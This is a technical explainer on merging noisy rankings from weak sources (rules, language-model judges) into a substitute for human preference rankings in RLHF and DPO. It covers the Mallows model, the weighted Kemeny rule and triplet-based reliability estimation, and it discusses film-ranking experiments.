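# Combining weak rankings of language-model responses as a substitute for human preference rankings

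## What is proposed, and what does it build on?

Language models learn to write by predicting the next word of existing text, and that alone does not make them follow instructions or tell the truth. Developers therefore add a further stage of training, which uses people's judgments of what the models write. A person (an annotator) reads several texts that a model has produced for the same prompt, and puts these responses in order from best to worst. Take the prompt "Why do we have leap years?" and four responses to it:

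- A: "The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun, so a calendar of 365 days would slip against the seasons. An extra day every four years, with a few exceptions, holds it in place."
- B: the same explanation, followed by two paragraphs on Julius Caesar and Pope Gregory XIII.
- C: "The Earth's spin is gradually slowing, and the extra day makes up for the lost time."
- D: "To keep the calendar right."

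Many annotators would choose the order A, B, D, C, since C is false and D is merely thin. Some would put B first.

Suppose there is no money for annotators. A one-line rule that puts longer responses first gives B, A, C, D. A second rule, which looks for the number 365, puts A and B above C and D but doesn't order the responses within each pair. A small language model, prompted to rank the four, might return A, C, B, D because C sounds like an explanation. All three are weak sources, meaning rules, programs, models or people whose rankings serve as noisy evidence. The proposal is to collect many such rankings, estimate how much to trust each source, and merge them into one ranking that replaces the annotator's.

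In this toy case, the two rules outvote the small model on B and C, which corrects a mistake. On A and B, the length rule and the small model cancel out, so the answer depends on knowing which is more reliable. On C and D, both make the same error, so counting votes cannot correct it.

### How a ranking trains a model

The combined ranking would feed into a procedure that took its familiar form with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Preference data consists of prompts, two or more responses to each, and a record of which responses the annotators preferred. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the leap-year ranking yields six and a ranking of nine yields 36.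 Pairs from the same ranking contain much of the same information. When the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together.

The pairs go into a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. Nobody tells it what the scores should be. It has to infer them from the comparisons, and the usual link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

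$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded preferences likely, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. A mislabeled pair therefore does the most damage when the model had correctly scored the better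 response much higher, which matters when the labels come from a length rule.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. It maximizes the average of $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have drifted from their values at the start of this training. The drift penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model would learn to produce odd texts that get high scores they don't deserve.

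Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. Under the RLHF objective, the best possible language model $\pi$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, that term cancels. Call the part that remains $s(x,y)$. It depends only on the language model and its starting point, so putting it in place of $r(x,y)$ in the reward model's loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

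$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders more wrongly.

Neither loss includes a term for who decided that $y_w$ beats $y_l$, so a combined ranking can replace a human one with no other change to the training. The quality of the result depends on what the ranking contains.

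### Why look for a substitute

Human rankings are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on practice as of 2026, describes a contract of around \$500,000 as small. Such a contract might deliver weekly batches of data over six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Comparisons also work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. A dataset therefore becomes less useful as the model changes, and a team that wants fresh comparisons has to buy again.

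The rankings are noisy too. Ouyang's team screened about 40 contractors, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat, but the contractors agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which had not been screened, agreed on 77.3%, and chance agreement would be 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, and the agreement rate alone can't separate them. Annotators also make systematic errors. Lambert lists biases toward long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and whatever the first few words suggest. Hiring more annotators averages out careless errors but doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers.

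### Weak supervision in its usual form

Labels for training machine-learning models were expensive well before chatbots, and one response was weak supervision, which means training on labels made by combining several cheap, error-prone sources. The best-known system for this is Snorkel, which Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built at Stanford.

Their running example is deciding whether a sentence from a medical paper that mentions a chemical and a disease reports that the chemical causes the disease. Instead of labeling tens of thousands of sentences by hand, an expert writes short programs called labeling functions. One checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. If it does, the function outputs "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease comes first. Otherwise it outputs nothing. Other functions look up the pair in a toxicology database and output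 "true" if the database lists the chemical as a cause of the disease and "false" if it lists it as a treatment.

Running every program on every sentence produces a large table of votes with many gaps and contradictions. Snorkel combines these votes by fitting a label model, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each program is and weights its votes accordingly. A plain majority vote would give an accurate program that rarely votes the same weight as an inaccurate one that always votes. The label model needs no correct answers, because it can estimate reliability from the pattern of agreements and disagreements among the programs, provided that its assumptions about how their errors are related are roughly right. It outputs a probability for each sentence, such as 0.9 that the answer is "true".

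Those probabilities become the training data for an end model, typically a neural network that takes the sentence itself as input. The end model can learn other wordings that tend to accompany "causes", so it can handle the many sentences that no rule covers. Across the tasks that Ratner and colleagues tried, the end models came within 3.6% on average of the performance of models trained on large hand-labeled sets, and the label model improved results by 5.8% over unweighted votes. Snorkel's users still need some hand labels, with one small set for developing their rules and another for the final test.

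### From yes-or-no labels to rankings of responses

Snorkel's label model works with categories, which suit rankings poorly. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and treating these as unrelated categories ignores that A, B, D, C is nearly the same as A, B, C, D and the exact reverse of C, D, B, A. In *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2021) removed the restriction to categories by building the label model on a distance between labels. For rankings, this distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The rest of the pipeline stays the same. Weak sources produce rankings, the label model weighs and combines them, and an end model learns from the result.

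The authors, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, ran their ranking experiments on films and board games, not chatbot responses, and their other tests ranged from predicting average ratings to parsing sentences. In July 2024, Changho Shin, the paper's first author, linked the work to language models in *Weak supervision for non-categorical applications + superalignment* (2024), a summary written for Snorkel AI, the company that sells Snorkel's commercial successor. After describing the ranking results, Shin wrote that the approach "could help better align large language models" by modeling how people rank responses.

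The proposal consists of that one sentence. Shin named no sources that might rank responses and reported no experiment on them. The post claims accuracy "comparable to human annotations" once there are enough sources, but the evidence comes from the earlier datasets, and applying it to chatbots is a large extrapolation. In the film experiment, the "correct" order came from average viewer ratings on one website and the best weak sources were average ratings on others, but a new chatbot response has no such ratings.

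Snorkel AI had already published a related method in January 2024. In *Scaling human preferences in AI*, its engineer Hoang Tran described using experts' labeling functions to build a reward model, which then ranked five responses to each of 10,000 prompts to supply pairs for DPO. The method used weak sources to help score single responses and did not merge rankings. Tran reported a gain of 7.4 points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses, but this is a vendor's account of its own product. Independent tests followed Shin's post. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) applied Snorkel's label model to pairs of responses, and *CARE* (2026) treats language-model judges as the noisy sources.

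### Two neighboring ideas

The proposal differs from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a single capable model replaces the annotators. Anthropic introduced RLAIF in 2022, using a mixture of human and AI preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper first posted in 2023, compared it directly with training on human feedback. The team prompted Google's PaLM 2 model to judge which of two responses was better, repeated the prompt with the order swapped, and averaged the results. People preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a baseline trained with neither method 71% of the time, against 73% for a model trained on human preferences. They were evenly split when comparing the RLAIF and human-feedback models directly. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

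RLAIF does not combine rankings or estimate reliability; it uses a single judge's preferences as the labels. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF now leave out human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Because RLAIF already succeeds as a substitute for annotators, a combined ranking must do more than cost less than they do. It must also beat a single strong judge on accuracy or price, or by diluting that judge's particular biases.

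The other half of Shin's post covers a second idea, weak-to-strong generalization. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. For reward models the results were "particularly poor". Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, studied which training examples make the effect possible. This work concerns what a strong model can learn from one weak model's labels, whereas Shin's proposal for rankings aims to combine several flawed sources into better labels before training. The two could work together, and a strong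 model trained on combined rankings might well become more accurate than the rankings, but evidence that one method works doesn't show that the other does.

### What would count as success

The most direct test is to compare the combined rankings with annotators' own. Annotators disagree with each other, so a perfect match is the wrong target. In the InstructGPT work, reward models trained on human comparisons predicted the choices of annotators outside the training data 69.6% of the time, so agreement of around 70% would be respectable on similar data.

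One can also train a reward model on the combined rankings and measure how often it picks the response that people preferred. The reward model could be more accurate than the rankings themselves if their errors are random enough to average out in training. Lambert is wary of relying on such scores and, in *Lecture 8*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers ultimately want a language model that behaves better.

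Measuring that takes a full training run and fresh human judgments of the output, and the result can differ from what simpler tests suggest. When Lee and colleagues trained models to avoid harmful replies, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human annotators' own labels. Training can also turn out worse than the simpler tests suggest. A combined ranking that slightly favors length might agree with annotators on most pairs but still lead RLHF to produce longer responses, because writing more is the easiest way to raise the score. Human evaluators may not catch this, since they also like long answers. Both of the models Lee's team trained wrote longer responses than the baseline, so the team had to correct for length before concluding that the improvement was real.

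## How can several rankings be combined when the right one is unknown?

Shin and colleagues first use the sources' rankings over many prompts to estimate how reliable each source is, and then use those estimates to merge the rankings for each prompt. The merging starts from a measure of how far apart two rankings are.

### Distance and equal votes

Without response D, the leap-year example has a concise correct answer (A), a padded correct answer (B) and a false answer (C). A language model prompted to act as a judge might rank them A-B-C, the length rule B-A-C, and a readability formula B-C-A.

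The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of responses that they put in opposite order. The judge and the length rule differ only over A and B, so their distance is 1. The judge and the readability formula differ over A and B and also over A and C, so their distance is 2. A complete reversal of three responses has the maximum distance, 3, and for $K$ responses the maximum is $K(K-1)/2$. All pairs count equally, so disagreeing about the order of a true answer and a false one adds 1 to the distance, just as it does for two answers that hardly anyone could tell apart.

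The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the rankings supplied. With three responses there are only six candidates to check:

| Candidate | Distance to judge (A-B-C) | Distance to length rule (B-A-C) | Distance to readability formula (B-C-A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B-A-C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B-C-A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A-C-B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
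| C-B-A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C-A-B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

B-A-C wins, so the padded answer ranks first. A majority vote on each pair gives the same ranking here, but pairwise majorities don't always form a ranking. If three sources returned A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities would put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Kemeny rule chooses only among complete orders, so it avoids this contradiction, but three orders tie in this example.

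Giving every source an equal vote works well when the sources are about equally good, but badly when one is good and the rest are nearly random. This is a real risk when the aim is to collect many easily obtained sources. Suppose one source orders 95% of pairs correctly and four others order pairs at random. A majority vote of the five is right on only 67% of pairs, and with 20 random sources instead of four, the figure drops to 58%.

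### A reliability parameter for each source

The label model gives each source $a$ its own reliability parameter $\theta_a$. Write $y$ for the true ranking of the responses to a prompt, $\lambda^a$ for the ranking from source $a$, and $d$ for the Kendall tau distance. In its basic form, the model of Shin and colleagues is

$$p(\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^m \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_{a=1}^{m}\theta_a\, d(\lambda^a,y)\Big)$$

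where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional pair that a source gets wrong multiplies the probability of its ranking by $e^{-\theta_a}$. At $\theta = 0$, all orders are equally likely and the source is useless. At $\theta = 0.69$, each wrong pair halves the probability. A source of that quality, ranking three responses, returns the right order 38% of the time and the exact reverse 5% of the time. At $\theta = 3$ it returns the right order about 90% of the time.

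With a single source, this is the Mallows model, which Colin Mallows proposed in 1957. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) describes the usual Mallows problem, which is to find a central ranking from many noisy rankings scattered around it with the same spread. Weak supervision is harder in two ways. Each prompt has its own true ranking, so the thousands of rankings that a source produces have different centers, and one can't average them. The several rankings for any single prompt do share a center, but they come from sources with different values of $\theta$.

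If those values were known, merging would be straightforward. The true ranking that makes the observed rankings most probable is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{a=1}^{m}\theta_a\, d(\lambda^a,y)$$

This is the weighted Kemeny rule, which reduces to the ordinary Kemeny rule when all the weights are equal. A source with $\theta = 0$ has no effect on the combined ranking.

The model represents reliability rather crudely. It gives each source one parameter for all prompts, but a length rule might do well on requests for detailed explanations and terribly on arithmetic. It also treats all wrong rankings at the same distance from the correct one as equally likely, which doesn't fit a readability formula that always gets technical answers wrong.

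Sources may also make the same mistakes because they depend on each other. When the dependent pairs are known, Shin and colleagues allow extra terms of the form $-\theta_{a,b}\, d(\lambda^a,\lambda^b)$ inside the exponential, which make sources $a$ and $b$ more likely to return similar rankings whatever the truth is. These terms don't contain $y$, so they affect the weighted Kemeny rule only through its weights. If someone enters the same length rule twice, a model with the right extra term splits one rule's weight between the two copies, while a model without it counts the rule twice. Someone has to decide which pairs of sources need such a term or estimate that from the data, and omitting a needed term is a large enough problem to need separate treatment.

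### Estimating reliability from agreement

The weights have to come from the rankings alone. The first step is to turn each ranking into a list with one entry for each pair of responses. The pairs are taken in the order (A, B), (A, C), (B, C), and an entry is +1 if the first response in the pair ranks higher and −1 otherwise. The judge's A-B-C becomes (+1, +1, +1), the length rule's B-A-C becomes (−1, +1, +1), and the readability formula's B-C-A becomes (−1, −1, +1).

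The lists preserve the Kendall tau distance between rankings, because the entry-by-entry products of two lists add up to the number of pairs minus twice that distance. For the judge and the readability formula, the products are −1, −1 and +1. There are 3 pairs and the distance is 2, so the sum is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1.

For each prompt, let $\lambda^a$ now stand for source $a$'s entry for a single pair, say (A, B), and let $Y$ be +1 when A is truly better and −1 when B is. The product $\lambda^a Y$ is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average over many prompts, $c_a$, is the source's correlation with the truth, which equals the share of pairs the source gets right minus the share it gets wrong. A source with 95% accuracy has $c_a = 0.9$, and one that guesses at random has $c_a = 0$.

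Nobody can compute $c_a$ directly, because $Y$ is unknown. But anyone can compute the average of $\lambda^a\lambda^b$, which measures how often two sources agree. Since $Y^2 = 1$,

$$\lambda^a\lambda^b = (\lambda^a Y)(\lambda^b Y)$$

If source $a$ being right says nothing about whether source $b$ is right, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda^a\lambda^b] = c_a c_b$$

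That is one equation with two unknowns. A third source $c$ supplies two more equations and only one more unknown, which is enough to solve for all three correlations:

$$c_a^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^a\lambda^b]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda^a\lambda^c]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^b\lambda^c]}$$

The method is built on this triplet identity. Independent sources agree more often than chance only if they track the same thing, so a source that often agrees with the others is probably tracking it well. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked out the identity for weak supervision with yes-or-no labels, and noted that a 2013 method for assessing crowd workers amounts to a simpler version of it. Estimating accuracy from agreement is still standard. For example, *SALUS* (2026) uses a label model to find wrong answers in benchmarks that test how well models turn plain-language questions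 into database queries. Its sources are checks on the queries and their results, and it has no correct labels to learn from.

The identity gives $c_a^2$, so it doesn't determine the sign of $c_a$. Three sources with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 agree with one another exactly as often as three with −0.9, −0.6 and −0.4, so we can't distinguish the two panels from agreement data alone, however much we collect. We have to assume that the sources are better than random on average or, if they are all independent, learn the sign for one source and use its agreement with the others to determine theirs. A few dozen comparisons by annotators could be enough to find that sign if the source is reasonably good.

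The identity also requires each source to be as accurate when A is better as when B is. A source that favors A is more accurate when A is better, and two such sources agree because they share this bias, regardless of their accuracy.

Sampling noise also gives an agreement computed from 1,000 prompts a typical error of about 0.03. This hardly matters if the true value is 0.54. But two sources that each have a correlation of 0.1 have an expected agreement of only 0.01, and if that number is the denominator, the estimate for the third source is useless. The error bound that Fu and colleagues prove shrinks with the square root of the number of examples but grows with the inverse fifth power of the weakest source's correlation, so halving that correlation makes the bound 32 times larger. Adding very poor sources can therefore damage the estimates for the good ones, even though the weights are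 meant to neutralize poor sources.

With ten sources, each source belongs to 36 possible triplets, and taking the mean or median of the 36 resulting estimates works better than relying on one. When Fu and colleagues used a single randomly chosen triplet for each source, performance dropped by 23.8 points on average.

### A worked example

Suppose that over many thousands of prompts, the judge and the length rule have an agreement of 0.54, meaning that the average product of their entries is 0.54 and they order 77% of pairs the same way. The judge and the readability formula have an agreement of 0.36, and the length rule and the readability formula 0.24. For the judge, the triplet identity gives

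$$c^2 = \frac{0.54 \times 0.36}{0.24} = 0.81$$

so its correlation with the truth is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the length rule and 0.4 for the readability formula. Since accuracy is $(1+c)/2$, the judge orders 95% of pairs correctly, the length rule 80% and the readability formula 70%. (All of these are generous for real sources.)

For the leap-year prompt, the judge ranks A above B, and the other two sources rank B above A. A source with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds in favor of its choice by $p/(1-p)$, which is 19 for the judge, 4 for the length rule and 2.33 for the readability formula. If A and B are equally likely to be better before any source is considered, the odds that A beats B are 19 / (4 × 2.33), or about 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.67.

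Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying odds, so the weights are log-odds, which are 2.94 for the judge, 1.39 for the length rule and 0.85 for the readability formula. The judge puts A above B, and its weight exceeds the combined 2.24 of the other two sources, which put B above A. The judge and the length rule put A above C, outweighing the readability formula by 4.33 to 0.85. All three sources put B above C. The combined ranking is therefore A-B-C, whereas equal votes gave B-A-C.

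The judge's choice wins only narrowly. If the judge's accuracy were 90%, its weight would be 2.20 and B would win. A five-point error in an estimated accuracy can therefore change which response a model later learns to prefer, but only when the result is close, as it is here.

### From pairs back to whole rankings

Treating the three pairs as separate questions is a simplification. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, but treating the pairs separately allows combinations that break this rule. In the example, these circular combinations, which match no ranking, get about 2% of the probability. Also, a source that wrongly moves C from last place to first gets two pairs wrong through a single error, so its pairwise answers aren't independent evidence.

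The Mallows parameter deals with this by treating the whole ranking as one object. To obtain it, one adds up a source's estimated error rates over all the pairs, which gives its expected distance from the truth. The judge errs on 5% of pairs, so with three pairs its expected distance is 0.15. The Mallows model gives the expected distance for any $\theta$ and any number of responses $K$:

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \frac{K e^{-\theta}}{1-e^{-\theta}} - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{j e^{-j\theta}}{1-e^{-j\theta}}$$

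A numerical search can then find the $\theta$ that produces each estimated distance. The results are 2.59 for the judge, 1.16 for the length rule and 0.70 for the readability formula. These are a little lower than the log-odds weights because, under the Mallows model, mistakes are rarer between responses that are far apart in the ranking. With only two responses, $\theta$ would equal the log-odds.

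A-B-C wins again under the weighted Kemeny rule, now with a lower total (2.56) than B-A-C (3.29). The probability that A beats B stays at about 0.67. The shortcut of treating pairs separately makes almost no difference for three responses, but I would be more careful about using it with nine.

Shin and colleagues used a simpler estimator in their own ranking experiments. It skips the +1 and −1 entries and works with average distances, on the assumption that these add up: the average distance between sources $a$ and $b$ equals $a$'s average distance from the truth plus $b$'s. Three sources again give three equations, and the solution for $a$ is

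$$D_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{ab} + D_{ac} - D_{bc}\big)$$

The assumption holds for numerical labels, such as ratings, when the errors are independent and average to zero. It isn't quite true of rankings, because two sources that both get a pair wrong agree with each other, which makes them look closer to the truth than they are. In the example, the three pairs of sources disagree on 23%, 32% and 38% of comparisons. From these, the formula gives error rates of 8.5% for the judge, 14.5% for the length rule and 23.5% for the readability formula. The correct rates are 5%, 20% and 30%.

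The sources stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. The simpler method then weights each source by the inverse of its estimated distance. This gives the judge a weight of 11.8 and the other two sources a combined weight of 11.2, so A-B-C narrowly wins. Log-odds weights based on the same error rates would have produced B-A-C.

### What the theorem guarantees

For the full method, Shin and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the correct values as the number of prompts grows. The result covers the probability that each of three sources puts a given pair in a given order when the true ranking is fixed. It relies on these conditions:

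- The three sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true ranking is fixed, one source's errors carry no information about another's.
- The signs are recoverable, for which it is enough that the sources are better than random on average.
- The prior is known, that is, how often each possible true ranking occurs.
- Only two true rankings are possible across the whole dataset.
- The numerical version of the rankings preserves distances, which the +1 and −1 lists do.

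The error shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of prompts grows. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many prompts, compared with four times as many at a square-root rate. The rate is slow because the full method doesn't assume a source is equally accurate in both directions. Without that symmetry, the method must solve a quadratic equation instead of using the simple identity, and taking the square root in the solution can turn a small error in the measured agreements into a much larger one. The number of responses matters far less because the bound depends only on its logarithm.

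To get from these probabilities to the values of $\theta$, the proof also requires every $\theta$ to exceed $4\ln 2$, or about 2.77, which means ordering neighboring responses correctly at least 94% of the time. Even the judge in the example, with a $\theta$ of 2.59, does not meet this condition.

### Do the conditions fit model responses?

The known prior is the easiest condition to meet. The labels A, B, C and D on a model's responses are arbitrary, so one can shuffle them at random for every prompt. Each response in a pair is then equally likely to be the better one, which makes the prior exactly 50%. The prior for films could differ, because films have fixed identities and a dataset might contain mostly pairs in which the first film is better.

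Shuffling also restores the symmetry that the simple identity needs. When the labels are random, a length rule can't favor a response for being labeled A. Language-model judges can favor whichever response appears first, so one has to shuffle the order of the responses too. With both precautions, there is no obvious reason to accept the slower rate of the quadratic version.

The limit of two true rankings is unworkable if taken literally, because after shuffling, all 24 orders of four responses are equally likely. Working pair by pair avoids much of this problem, since a pair has only two possible orders, but some of it remains. Sources are more accurate at ordering the best and worst responses than at ordering two that are adjacent in the true ranking. When two responses are close in quality, all the sources are more likely to err, so their errors on a pair are correlated even if they are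 independent given the full ranking.

The resulting error appears to be small. For example, three sources that rank four responses and follow the Mallows model with $\theta = 0.69$ would order adjacent responses correctly 67% of the time and the best and worst responses correctly 84% of the time. Their average accuracy is 72.7%, and the triplet identity would estimate it at 73.6%. More data won't remove this error, but it is small compared with the noise one should expect anyway. Prompts that differ a lot in difficulty would produce a larger error of the same kind.

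Human annotators would probably not meet the 94% requirement either. If one true ranking existed and their errors were independent, the 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors would imply that each was about 84% accurate. But the requirement seems to come from the proof more than from a real limit on the method. The expected distance always falls as $\theta$ rises, so one can still solve for $\theta$ below the threshold, though without the proven error rate.

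Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a way that matters, because judges and rules may well both favor long answers. The assumption of a single true ranking is also doubtful when annotators want different things.

*Lifting Weak Supervision To Structured Prediction* (Vishwakarma, Roberts and Sala, 2022) is a follow-up from the same university by three researchers who also worked on the original method. They criticize the theorem more directly, calling the settings in which its guarantee holds "highly restrictive". They simulated a setting that suited the theorem, with three sources ranking four items and only two true rankings in the data, and found that the original method's estimates of $\theta$ barely improved as the number of samples grew. The slow fourth-root rate might partly explain this poor result, and so might the additive shortcut if the comparison used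 it.

Their alternative gives every possible ranking a set of coordinates that preserves all the distances between rankings, multiplies together the coordinates of three sources' rankings, and averages the products over the dataset. These three-way averages contain more information than pairwise agreements, and a technique called tensor decomposition can split them into one component for each true ranking. In the simulations, both the estimates and the combined rankings improved with more data.

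It isn't clear that this helps with chatbot responses. The simulations, like the original theorem, had two true rankings. The new guarantee allows more, but it requires two types of coordinates, with at least as many of each type as there are possible true rankings. Four responses have 24 orders and therefore at most 24 coordinates in total, so the guarantee as stated can't cover the case in which all 24 orders occur. Vishwakarma and colleagues say a more complex analysis could relax this requirement.

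### Partial rankings, ties and abstentions

Real sources often give partial rankings. A judge might compare only two of the four responses, and the 365 rule from the leap-year example ties A with B and C with D.

If a source ranks only some of the responses, it is natural to count only the pairs in that subset. Fotakis and colleagues build a version of the Mallows model on this idea. They show that recovering a single true ranking from equally reliable rankings depends on how many times each pair is compared. Longer partial rankings help by supplying more comparisons, but they don't reduce the number needed per pair. Shin and colleagues tested their own extension to partial rankings on simulated lists of ten items, varying how many items each source ranked, and estimated weights still beat equal ones. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank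 Aggregation*, also judge rankers from their rankings alone, but their model divides the items into relevant and background items and applies the Mallows model only to the order of the relevant ones. They also extend it to partial lists. Dividing the items this way could suit search results better than responses, since a prompt with four responses has no background items to discard.

Ties need a different treatment, because the 365 rule does cover all four responses. In the list of entries, one can write 0 for A against B and for C against D, so that each tie counts as an abstention, and keep the entries for the four pairs that the rule does order. The basic Mallows model doesn't allow this, because it assigns probabilities only to complete orders. In a test on search results, Shin and colleagues avoided ties by choosing documents that all had different relevance grades. Someone ranking responses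 with simple rules can't do the same, because a yes-or-no check usually ties most of the responses.

When a rule can't rank a pair, letting it abstain works better than filling the gap with a coin flip. Suppose a rule ranks only 20% of pairs and gets 95% of those right. If random votes fill in the rest, its measured accuracy is 59%, and its log-odds weight drops from 2.94 to 0.36. The rule then has little influence even on the pairs it ranks well. When Fu and colleagues replaced abstentions with random votes in their system, performance fell by 25.6 points.

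Abstentions make reliability harder to estimate. Two rules that each cover a random 20% of pairs overlap on only 4%, so 10,000 prompts yield about 400 shared comparisons for any pair of labels. The typical error in the rules' estimated agreement then rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Because the labels are arbitrary, one can pool all the pairs from each prompt to recover some precision, though comparisons from the same prompt are partly redundant.

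### The cost of an exact search

Finding the best ranking under the Kemeny rule, with or without weights, is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of items grows. This hardly matters for responses. With four responses, for instance, a computer can try all 24 possible orders. InstructGPT's annotators sometimes ranked nine responses, which have 362,880 possible orders. Trying them all is manageable for one prompt but wasteful for 100,000 prompts.

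Finding the exact best order doesn't require checking every possible order, because the penalty for placing a response last depends on which responses come before it, but not on their order. A program can find the best order for every pair of responses, use those results to find the best order for every group of three, and continue up to the full set. For nine responses, this takes about 2,300 steps instead of checking 362,880 complete orders.

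Approximate methods exist for much longer lists. Fotakis and colleagues use a simple one that counts, for each item, how many others rank above it in at least half of the rankings that contain both, then sorts the items by that count. This method ignores differences in the rankings' reliability, but one could replace the plain majorities with weighted ones.

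## How well did the method work on films and board games?

The original evidence for the ranking method comes mostly from films. Shin and colleagues merged data on about 5,000 films from the websites TMDb and IMDb, then drew 5,000 random sets of five films for training and 1,000 for testing. No film appeared in both the training and test sets. They used the films' average user ratings on TMDb to determine the correct order for each set.

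The team combined the weak sources' rankings of the training sets with the additive shortcut, then trained an end model on the result. The end model was a small neural network that scored each film from facts such as its genre, cast, keywords and running time. Its training loss treats a ranking as a series of choices (the best of five films, then the best of the remaining four, and so on) and is lower when the network gives the recorded choices a higher probability. With only two films, this is the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models, so the end model scores films much as a reward model scores responses.

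The measure is the Kendall tau distance, the share of the ten pairs in each test set that the end model orders differently from TMDb. Random guessing would score 0.5, and lower is better.

### Three good sources and three bad ones

Three of the real sources ranked films by average scores on IMDb, MovieLens and Rotten Tomatoes. Three cruder ones used popularity, revenue and number of votes. For comparison, the team trained the end model on varying shares of the true TMDb rankings.

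| Rankings used to train the end model | Kendall tau distance |
|---|---|
| True rankings, 10% of the training sets | 0.2731 |
| True rankings, 25% | 0.2465 |
| True rankings, 50% | 0.2313 |
| True rankings, 100% | 0.2282 |
| Rotten Tomatoes alone | 0.2495 |
| MovieLens alone | 0.2358 |
| IMDb alone | 0.2289 |
| Three rating sites, equal votes | 0.2273 |
| Three rating sites, label model | 0.2274 |
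| Three rating sites and three bad sources, equal votes | 0.2504 |
| Three rating sites and three bad sources, label model | 0.2437 |

The end model did as well with the three rating sites as with all of the true rankings. Giving each site an equal vote produced the same result, so the label model contributed nothing. IMDb alone was almost as good, so combining sources helped very little.

Weighting the sources helped once the team added the bad ones. The label model then beat equal votes by 0.0067, or one more correct pair in every 150. The team didn't report how much the film results varied between runs. In their board-game experiment, the weak-supervision result varied by about 0.001 between runs. If the film runs were similarly stable, the gap of 0.0067 is probably real. The gap of 0.0008 between the three rating sites and the full set of true rankings is probably noise.

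The label model undid only about 30% of the harm that the bad sources caused when every source had an equal vote. Leaving out the bad sources, or using only IMDb, would have worked better. Someone with true rankings for even 100 sets could probably have spotted the bad sources by checking each source against those rankings, and that would have helped more than the weighting did.

The additive shortcut, which weights each source by the inverse of its estimated error rate, may explain part of this. A source that orders pairs at random is wrong on half of them, so its weight is 2. A source that is wrong on 20% of pairs gets a weight of 5. Three random sources would therefore outweigh one good one, whereas log-odds weights would give the random sources no influence. The bad sources may also agree with each other because popularity, revenue and vote counts all tend to grow with the size of a film's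 audience. A label model that treats them as independent will then overestimate their accuracy.

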